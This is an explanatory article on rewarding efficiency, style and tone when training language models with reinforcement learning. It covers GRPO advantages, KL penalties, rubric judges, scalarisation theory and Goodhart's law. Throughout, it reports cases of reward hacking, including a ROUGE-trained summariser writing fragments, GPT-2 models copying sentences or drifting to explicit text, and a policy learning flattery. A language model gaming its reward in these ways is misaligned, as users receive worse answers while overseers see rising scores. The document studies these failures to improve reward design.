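# Rewarding efficiency, style and tone in reinforcement learning for language models

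## How a quality other than correctness becomes a reward

A large language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. They then train it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning usually follows. In this stage, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

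In mathematics and programming, the score can be whether the answer is right. Users also care about how long the answer takes to arrive and to read, and they notice clumsy prose or a cold tone. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, being able to check correctness does not determine what to reward or by how much, and a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or length. To reward any of these qualities, the developer must first express it as a number.

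### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for any prompt. In each training step, the policy produces several complete outputs, called *rollouts*, for every prompt in a batch. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, its *reward*. The algorithm then calculates the rollout's *advantage*, which is how far its reward is above or below the rewards of comparable rollouts. The update raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The next step samples from the updated policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

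With nothing to hold it back, the policy would go wherever the reward rises. Most versions of the method therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

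where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently the two models spread probability over outputs; it is zero when they agree exactly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting, and developers have set it very differently. DeepSeek used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and 0.001 for R1-Zero, where it also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the anchor itself moved. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves the penalty out altogether, for simplicity and to save memory.

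*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the algorithm behind many of the experiments in this field, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

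$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. So a reward has an effect only when it differs among rollouts for the same prompt. If all sixteen rollouts in a group are equally polite, a reward for politeness adds the same amount to each, and subtracting the mean removes it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a group whose correctness scores are nearly all the same adds almost nothing to the update, however many of its rollouts were wrong.

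In the basic version, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If an answer has one graceful sentence and nine padded ones, training raises or lowers the probability of all ten together. It can distinguish the two kinds of sentence only by comparing many rollouts.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy answers one mathematics question four times. Two answers are correct, at 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and two are wrong, at 1,000 and 8,000. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, regardless of length. Subtracting 0.1 or 0.2 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens makes the reward depend on length too.

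| Rollout | Tokens | Reward at 0.1 | Advantage | Reward at 0.2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2,000 | 0.8 | 1.21 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Correct, long | 6,000 | 0.4 | 0.54 | −0.2 | 0.19 |
| Wrong, short | 1,000 | −0.1 | −0.29 | −0.2 | 0.19 |
| Wrong, long | 8,000 | −0.8 | −1.46 | −1.6 | −1.58 |

At 0.1 the reward does roughly what a developer would hope. Both correct answers gain, both wrong ones lose, and the short correct answer gains more than twice as much as the long one. At 0.2 the long correct answer and the short wrong one tie. Both also lie above the group's mean of −0.35, so the update makes the wrong answer *more* likely. The turning point comes even earlier, at about 0.154 per 1,000 tokens, where the short wrong answer draws level with the mean. (These figures divide by the number of rollouts when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less would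 turn 1.21 into 1.05, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

A smaller penalty fixes the problem for this group, but it makes almost no difference on a prompt where all four rollouts are correct and have the same lengths as before. Correctness adds 1 to every reward, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves only the differences in length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the size of the penalty. Whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the advantages are 0.79, −0.61, 1.14 and −1.31, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are the same when all four answers are wrong, so on a question that the policy cannot yet solve, this penalty trains it to give shorter wrong answers. This is one reason why some experiments on shorter reasoning penalize length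 only in correct answers.

### Where the score comes from

The example used a token counter and a check against the right answer. Most rewards for efficiency, style or tone come from one of four sources, which differ in how closely they measure the intended quality.

The simplest method is a **counter**, software that counts the tokens in a rollout or times how long a program takes to run. The measurement is exact and takes almost no compute. The developer usually wants a lower computing bill or an answer that doesn't waste the reader's time. Token count tracks the bill closely, but it is only a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for the reader's time, because cutting a necessary caveat lowers the count just as much as cutting a repetition. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports using different length penalties and context windows for each of the model's reasoning modes, so that users can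 choose between quick and lengthy thinking.

A **rule check** is a small program that tests an output for a specific property, such as whether the final answer matches the reference, the code passes its tests, or the reasoning sits between the required tags. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for accuracy and format. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a language reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, as a proxy for readability. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly reduced performance, and that the company kept it because people prefer the result. The accuracy reward also has a limitation, since checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning behind it unexamined.

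For qualities that no rule can express, developers train a **reward model**. People compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network learns to score outputs in a way that predicts those picks. The score is used as a measure of helpfulness, warmth or good writing, but it can be wrong if the network mispredicts what this particular set of raters would pick, or if their picks don't reflect the intended quality. The comparisons don't always come from people. For R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models judge each pair of answers four times, in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths, to guard against the length bias that studies of raters and judges have documented.

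The newest source is an **LLM judge** with a *rubric*, meaning a second language model that scores the output against a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for a virtue and negative for a fault. The judge answers yes or no to each, so that $g_k$ is 1 or 0, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

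A rubric for replies to customers might give a weight of 3 to "answers the question", 1 to "uses plain words" and −2 to "flatters the customer". A reply that answers in jargon without flattery scores (3 + 2)/6, or 0.83. One that answers in plain words but flatters the customer scores 4/6, or 0.67. An empty reply still scores 0.33 because it contains no flattery.

Rubrics are cheap to produce, because language models can write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each prompt, and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Judging can be cheap too. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 in judge costs for a 50-step training run. At the best of that run's ten checkpoints, the number of validation answers with a perfect rubric score had risen from 21 to 30 out of 81. A reader can also see why an answer received its score,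 which is harder when a reward model gives only a number. But a rubric score directly measures one model's yes-or-no verdicts on a list of criteria. No program can confirm that "expressive" was the right verdict, and someone still had to decide that meeting those criteria amounts to good writing.

### Reward hacking, and two early experiments

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving the quality it was meant to represent. It can happen without any intention on the model's part, because the update favours outputs that scored above the group's average, so a shortcut that scores well becomes more common. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces a further weakness of learned rewards to changes in the policy. A reward model is trained on a finite set of outputs, and it has to extrapolate as the policy's outputs become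 less like that set.

An early, clear case used a standard metric as the reward instead of a learned one. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise news articles, using ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a summary written by a person. They compared supervised training, reinforcement learning on ROUGE, and a mixture of the two, then had five people rate each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10.

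| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model that scored highest on the metric wrote the worst summaries. One, about a Formula 1 race, starts with sensible sentences and then breaks into fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's readable version scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 instead, which counts overlapping word pairs, the summaries had different flaws. They almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

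The mixture worked because the supervised part kept the model close to ordinary written English, much as the KL penalty does now. Other researchers tried better rewards. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added rewards for covering the important points and for stating only what follows from the source. Raters found its summaries more relevant and more readable than those of a supervised baseline.

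Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the metric with human judgments. They had a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model continue short excerpts from novels. Raters saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate task, the most "vividly descriptive". (An earlier design asked for scores from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as the policy changed.) The researchers trained a reward model on the raters' choices, then used PPO to train the policy against it.

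After training on about 5,000 human comparisons, raters preferred the model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons did no better. Raters also preferred the sentiment model 77% of the time to one trained with an automatic classifier of product reviews, which suggests that the human judgments captured something the classifier missed. These results are good evidence that a model can learn a style from human choices, but the task was small, since the continuations were about a sentence long and raters judged them on one quality.

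Raters judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model rewarded by the classifier produced strings like "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In another run, a programming mistake flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English but trained towards whatever raters liked least. Because the instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run, so they didn't notice until training had finished.

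Summarisation, in the same paper, went less well despite high scores. After 60,000 comparisons, raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did in 71% of cases on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what one wanted from a summary. The copied summaries were far more accurate than the paraphrased ones, but the researchers still concluded that raters had evaluated something other than the intended quality.

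### How practice has changed since

Rewards learned from human preferences replaced overlap metrics and became the standard way to train chatbots; Wang and colleagues list GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as examples. Developers then returned to rule-based rewards for reasoning. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because they had led to reward hacking in large training runs. It used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking again.

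By 2026 DeepSeek had stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy itself judges the outputs with the help of rubrics, and training improves its judging along with its writing. Ziegler and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2019, with one network shared between the policy and the reward model, but could not make it work because they had two million training episodes and only up to 60,000 human labels. DeepSeek claims that its version scores robustly with few human annotations. The company also trained more than ten specialist models separately and then trained a single model to match them, rather than putting every reward into one run.

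Other developers keep a rule-based check in the reward as a safeguard. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how a digital environment will respond to an agent's actions, gives a five-part rubric nine times the weight of a rule-based check, which it describes as an anchor against reward hacking. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several Chinese models. The GLM-5 team's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness, creativity and coherence. Developers often document these criteria only in part, so outsiders can seldom tell how much weight a quality like expressiveness carries in a finished model.

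## Theory: what is lost when several qualities are added into one number

GRPO needs one number per rollout, so a developer who wants answers to be correct, short and pleasant to read has to merge three scores. This is called *scalarisation*, and researchers usually do it with a weighted sum, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. Some goals can't be expressed as any single number. Others can, but not as a weighted sum, and this second problem is much easier to fix.

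### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a related claim about intelligence, which they thought "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They acknowledged that agents often pursue several things at once, but argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regarded methods built for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases.

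In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that this was backwards, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles the scalar case. They argued that a weighted sum cannot reach certain trade-offs, whatever the weights, and that some preferences, such as a strict order of priorities, cannot be expressed as a scalar at all. An agent that sees only the total also has little information to help it adapt when priorities change. Their example from language is a speaker who wants to persuade someone now without losing that person's long-term trust, though they granted that a scalar reward is enough for agents to develop language. They also pointed to animals, which have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and social bonding. That seems weaker evidence, since a single reward might also have worked.

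*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. A goal here is a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and a history is the sequence of everything an agent observed and did. For each axiom, the last column gives an example of a goal for language models that breaks it.

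| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Refusing to compare a kind answer with an accurate one |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | Preferring brief to warm, warm to thorough, and thorough to brief |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one does not reverse the preference between them | Requiring a minimum level of warmth on average |
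| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Putting correctness strictly before style |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor between 0 and 1 | Wanting the second sentence to open differently from the first |

The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory and are enough to guarantee that every complete history can be given a number. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth so that a reward could depend on the agent's most recent step alone. The first four matter more in language-model training, where the scorer usually assigns a number to the whole rollout.

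Developers can easily break continuity without noticing. Many would say that correctness comes first and that style should only settle ties. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points and good style earns up to 1. Every correct answer then outscores every wrong one, but training raises the *average* reward, which can still be higher for a less accurate policy. A policy that is right 90% of the time, with a style score of 0.2, averages 2.0. One that is right 80% of the time, with a style score of 0.9, averages 2.5. Giving correctness more than 7 points would reverse this ranking, but the problem would return for two policies closer in accuracy.

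Completeness is a separate worry because, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals whose parts are comparable and share a common scale. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that expressiveness is only one question to ask about rewards, and that much of their history has more to do with how easy they are to compute with. GRPO, for example, needs numerical rewards because it subtracts a group mean from each one, which it could not do with an order of priorities.

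### Trade-offs that no weights select

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Anyone who wants more of each quality can ignore the policies off the front, but choosing among the policies on the front means deciding how much of one quality to give up for another.

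Suppose there are three policies whose answers are scored on two qualities, say thoroughness and readability, and that each policy's scores are the same for every answer. Let $w$ be the weight on thoroughness and $1-w$ the weight on readability.

| Policy | Thoroughness | Readability | Sum at w = 0.2 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.8 | At least 0.3 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | No |
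| B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |

All three are on the Pareto front, because A is less readable than C and B is less thorough than C. Yet no value of $w$ selects C, because C always scores 0.4. A scores $w$ and B scores $1-w$, so at least one of them always scores 0.5 or more. Requiring at least 0.3 on each quality rules out A and B and leaves C.

C never has the highest weighted sum because the front has a dent there. If C scored 0.6 on both qualities, it would have the highest sum for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. With C's actual scores, a developer who gradually raises $w$ will see the best policy jump from B to A at 0.5, and might wrongly conclude that no balanced policy exists.

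Roijers and colleagues, in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), describe a mining company in the same position. It can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two clients, even if it would not be the most profitable site at any mineral prices. They also note that people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between real alternatives. This suggests training several policies with different weights and reading their outputs before choosing one, although in the example above this would still produce only A and B.

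### Averages and single answers

If a coin toss decides whether A or B answers each prompt, the average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which dominates C's (0.4, 0.4). Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, if only averages matter, mixtures of policies that are each selected by some weighting can match or beat every other policy. Weighted sums therefore lose very little when only averages matter.

But a user receives one answer, not an average. The coin toss makes that answer either thorough but unreadable or readable but empty. If every answer needs some of both qualities, C is better than the mixture.

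The multi-objective literature has names for these two views. Hayes and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), call them *scalarised expected returns* (SER) and *expected scalarised returns* (ESR). If $q$ is the list of quality scores for an answer and $u$ is a function that turns the list into one number, then

$$\text{SER} = u(\mathbb{E}[q]), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}[u(q)]$$

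SER averages the scores and then applies $u$ to the averages, while ESR applies $u$ to each answer's scores and then averages the results. If $u$ is the lower of the two scores, the coin-toss policy gets 0.5 under SER and 0 under ESR, while C gets 0.4 under both. With a weighted sum the order makes no difference, so a developer who uses one doesn't have to choose between SER and ESR.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, being early on some days makes up for being late on others, so SER applies. If every late arrival brings a fine, each journey has to succeed by itself, so ESR applies. Both can apply to one system. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of workers who handle toxic substances. A high dose can harm a worker within a day, while smaller doses do damage over a month or over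 years, so a responsible employer has to limit exposure on all three timescales. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods deal with only one timescale at a time. A chatbot raises similar concerns, since the operator's computing bill depends on average length over millions of answers, but readability matters in each answer.

ESR is awkward for many reinforcement learning methods because they split the value of a policy into the reward so far and the reward still to come, and a non-linear $u$ does not split that way. GRPO avoids this difficulty when a scorer reads the whole rollout. A developer can then use the lower of two scores as the reward.

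The penalty for drifting from the starting model also changes the A/B/C example somewhat. The objective in the previous section has a known solution, in which the probability of each output is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a single model starts by giving C-like answers 80% of the time and A-like and B-like answers 10% each, and that training uses equal weights. The share of C-like answers falls to about 60% with $\beta = 0.1$ and to below 3% with $\beta = 0.02$. A strong penalty therefore preserves some of the balanced answers, but only because the model was already producing them, and the reward still scores them lower than the A-like and B-like answers.

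### Constraints and thresholds instead of weights

A weight sets the rate at which one quality trades off against another, so enough of one can always make up for the loss of another. A constraint sets a minimum that must be met however high the other qualities score. The developer can apply this minimum to the policy's average or to each answer, with quite different consequences.

If a developer wants as much thoroughness as possible while keeping average readability at 0.3 or more, the best choice in the example is to use A for 70% of prompts and B for 30%. No fixed weights make that mixture the only best choice. At $w = 0.5$ all mixtures of A and B tie, and at any other weight the sum is highest for A or B alone. Bowling and colleagues cite work by Szepesvári showing that ordinary scalarisation cannot, in general, solve such problems.

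They also show that a constraint on averages can break the independence axiom, in which case the reward hypothesis does not cover the goal. In a simple example, three policies have thoroughness and readability scores of P (0.5, 0.3), Q (0.9, 0.2) and R (0.1, 0.8). With the same floor on average readability, P is acceptable and Q is not, so P is better. Mixing each equally with R gives averages of (0.3, 0.55) for P and (0.5, 0.5) for Q. Both mixtures are acceptable, and the one with Q is more thorough, so the preference reverses.

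A floor on each answer doesn't cause this problem. The developer can reward thoroughness only when the answer's readability is at least 0.3, and give zero otherwise. Each answer still gets a single number, and training still maximises the average of those numbers, so this case counts against the weighted sum but is consistent with the reward hypothesis. Much of the disagreement between Silver and colleagues and Vamplew and colleagues therefore looks smaller. The objection about unreachable trade-offs applies to sums, and a different formula can often meet it. Strict priorities and incomparable goals are a problem for any scalar.

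In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) use a threshold of this kind to train image-captioning models. Their reward for clear and fluent language counts only if the caption's length is within a set range relative to a reference caption's. They preferred this to a steady penalty for differing from the reference length, which they thought would make the model settle on that length too early. They kept separate rewards for accuracy and coverage, and normalised each reward before adding them together, because GRPO treats rollouts with equal summed rewards the same.

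Thresholds have drawbacks too. If every rollout in a group falls below the floor, they all get the same reward and GRPO has no signal to learn from, whereas a weighted sum would still give a higher reward to the one that came closest. Above the floor, improving the quality further does not increase the reward. Someone also has to choose the floor, and justifying 0.3 over 0.4 may be no easier than choosing a weight.

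### Goodhart's law and omitted qualities

So far the scores have been accurate, and the only difficulty has been combining them. In practice, a reward also leaves qualities out or measures them badly. *Goodhart's law*, which researchers trace to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people try to raise it. For example, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective. The law is a rule of thumb, but two formal results show when something like it must hold.

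*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose reward includes only some of them. The person always wants more of every attribute, but the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

One theorem that follows from this is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because the machine could still turn any amount above the minimum into reward. That minimum may be tolerable, so a second theorem adds a condition, roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy this condition. Full optimisation then ends below any given level of utility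 if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
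|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

These illustrative values fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formula, with zero as the minimum. The reward rises throughout, while utility rises and then falls below its starting level. The two researchers found the same pattern in their own simulation, whichever two attributes they put into the reward.

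The qualities of a language model's response compete for space when length is limited, since a sympathetic opening uses tokens that could have gone to the explanation. But they do not always compete, and a model early in training can often improve in several ways at once. Ye and colleagues evaluated CapRL-3B, an image-captioning model that other researchers had trained to write captions useful for answering questions. Compared with the model it started from, its score for usefulness rose from 70.0 to 82.6. Its score in head-to-head judgments of the captions, which the reward omitted, fell from −34.0 to −50.6, and the captions became about three times as long. Yet a separate measure of correctness and completeness, also omitted from the reward, rose from 43.3 to 48.6.

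The assumption of full optimisation fits less well, because developers stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum. Quality scores also usually have a fixed range, so utility cannot fall without limit. The theorem is therefore better used as a warning that optimisation can lower utility than as a forecast of how far utility will fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete reward can still lead to real improvement under certain conditions. If the machine holds every omitted attribute constant, each gain in reward is a real gain. If the reward covers the attributes that matter most at the starting point, and the machine wastes no resources, small enough changes are improvements. And if the person regularly updates the reward as priorities shift, the improvement can continue.

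The penalty on drift measures changes in the probability of outputs, not changes in quality, so it does not necessarily hold omitted qualities constant. Suppose a model opens 20% of its answers with flattery, and training makes it do so every time while changing nothing else. The KL divergence is then $\ln(1/0.2)$, or about 1.6. At the $\beta$ of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is 0.064, and at R1-Zero's 0.001 it is 0.0016. A judge that scores flattering answers even slightly higher would increase the reward by more than the penalty reduces it.

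Early stopping fits the theory better, because utility in the example rises before it falls. Experiments that over-optimise learned reward models show a similar curve. DeepSeek did a version of this when it used preference rewards only near the end of R1's training. It is hard to know when to stop, because the reward is still rising when utility begins to drop, so someone has to check the omitted qualities separately.

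A reward can also go wrong by giving credit for something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. In the example analysed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent given even a little of this credit may earn the most reward by staying at the intermediate step forever. The example depends on a task that never ends, so it does not apply directly to a single answer with a length limit. It is more relevant to long-running agents that are rewarded for signs of progress.

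### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens at the end of optimisation, while Skalse and colleagues ask whether anything can go wrong during it. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

Their introductory example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. Ignoring small differences in value is also risky. Rewarding the rooms equally is safe if they are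 worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards score cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the kitchen is worth more to the owner than the other two combined.

The robot either cleans each room or does not, so it has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave the same way, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it does not rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. When policies can vary continuously in every direction, no such proxy exists.

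A proxy that is a weighted sum can rise while the true value falls. Suppose the true value of an answer weights two qualities equally, while the proxy weights them 0.6 and 0.4. If the first quality rises by 0.05 and the second falls by 0.06, the proxy rises by 0.006 and the true value falls by 0.005. Whenever the proxy and the true value weight the qualities in different proportions, some small change has this effect, provided the policy can make it. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy does not prevent this, because that set still leaves room for small changes in every direction. The same is true of policies close to the starting model, so limiting drift does not make a proxy unhackable.

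The continuous result does not strictly apply to a language model, because it assumes a set of policies with volume in the space of all possible policies. A model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible texts, so the policies it can represent have no volume in that space. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without volume where an unhackable proxy exists, and others where none does. In practice, though, unless the proxy and the true reward favour exactly the same direction of change in the parameters, some small update will raise one and lower the other.

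Choosing between saved checkpoints is closer to the finite case. A developer who picks one of ten checkpoints by reward is comparing only ten policies, and an imperfect proxy may well rank them correctly. However, the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that the developer's proxy ranks them correctly.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the harmful change. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition that suits language models better. They define reward hacking relative to a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025)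 describes this definition as the less strict one. The summariser that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE alone would meet it if their supervised model is the base policy and the raters' scores are the true reward, because raters scored the summariser lower than the supervised model on both readability and relevance.

That case is clear because both ratings fell. If training makes a model warmer but less accurate, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not settle the case until someone decides how much accuracy the extra warmth is worth.

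## Arguments from philosophy and social science about qualities that resist measurement

Asking how much accuracy some extra warmth is worth assumes that there is an answer, and some philosophers doubt that there always is one. A score might also fail to capture a quality such as good tone or elegance for other reasons. The right tone depends on the situation, people disagree about it, and there may be no rate at which its components can be traded against each other. Developers can do far more about some of these problems than others.

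### The right tone depends on the situation

A sentence of sympathy belongs in a letter of condolence but is padding in a reply to a bug report, so a reward that counts sympathetic phrases will push one of the two in the wrong direction. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue more generally that a robot cannot track how good its options are by tracking their descriptive features, though designers usually assume it can.

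In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land an average family needed to support itself, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the area could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can count acres without knowing the soil, but the count doesn't show whether the land can feed a family. Token counts and format checks can likewise be applied without understanding a response, but they don't show whether it meets the reader's needs.

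This argument is strong against fixed features but weak against scores in general. A judge that reads both the prompt and the output can reward sympathy in response to one prompt and not another. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model wrote a new rubric for each prompt, so the rubrics can make this distinction explicit. GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt, so nobody has to decide whether a good condolence letter is better than a good reply to a bug report.

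Context that never reaches the scorer is harder to deal with. A user who writes "My build is broken again" may want a one-line fix or may be about to abandon the project, and the scorer can't tell which from the message alone.

### Whether two good answers can always be ranked

Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each is ahead in some respects, and neither seems to be ahead overall. Philosophers usually attribute this to ignorance, to the two being incomparable, or to the vagueness of words like "better". Chang points out that all these explanations share the assumption that if two things are comparable, one must be better than, worse than, or as good as the other. She proposes a fourth relation, being *on a par*.

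Her case starts from the *small-improvement argument*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out in general form. The argument can be applied to two replies to a worried user that differ in tone. Reply A is brisk and exact, while reply B is gentler but slower to reach the point.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, which is A with one clumsy phrase fixed, is better than A.
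3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Steps 2 and 3 therefore rule out equality, and step 1 has already ruled out the other two relations.

Single scores cannot reproduce this pattern. If neither A nor B has the higher score, their scores are equal, so A+ scores higher than both. Chang concludes that it is unclear how standard utility functions could model such preferences. In terms of the reward hypothesis, these preferences violate the completeness axiom.

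A reward model will return scores anyway. Developers usually fit one with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores $u$ into a probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

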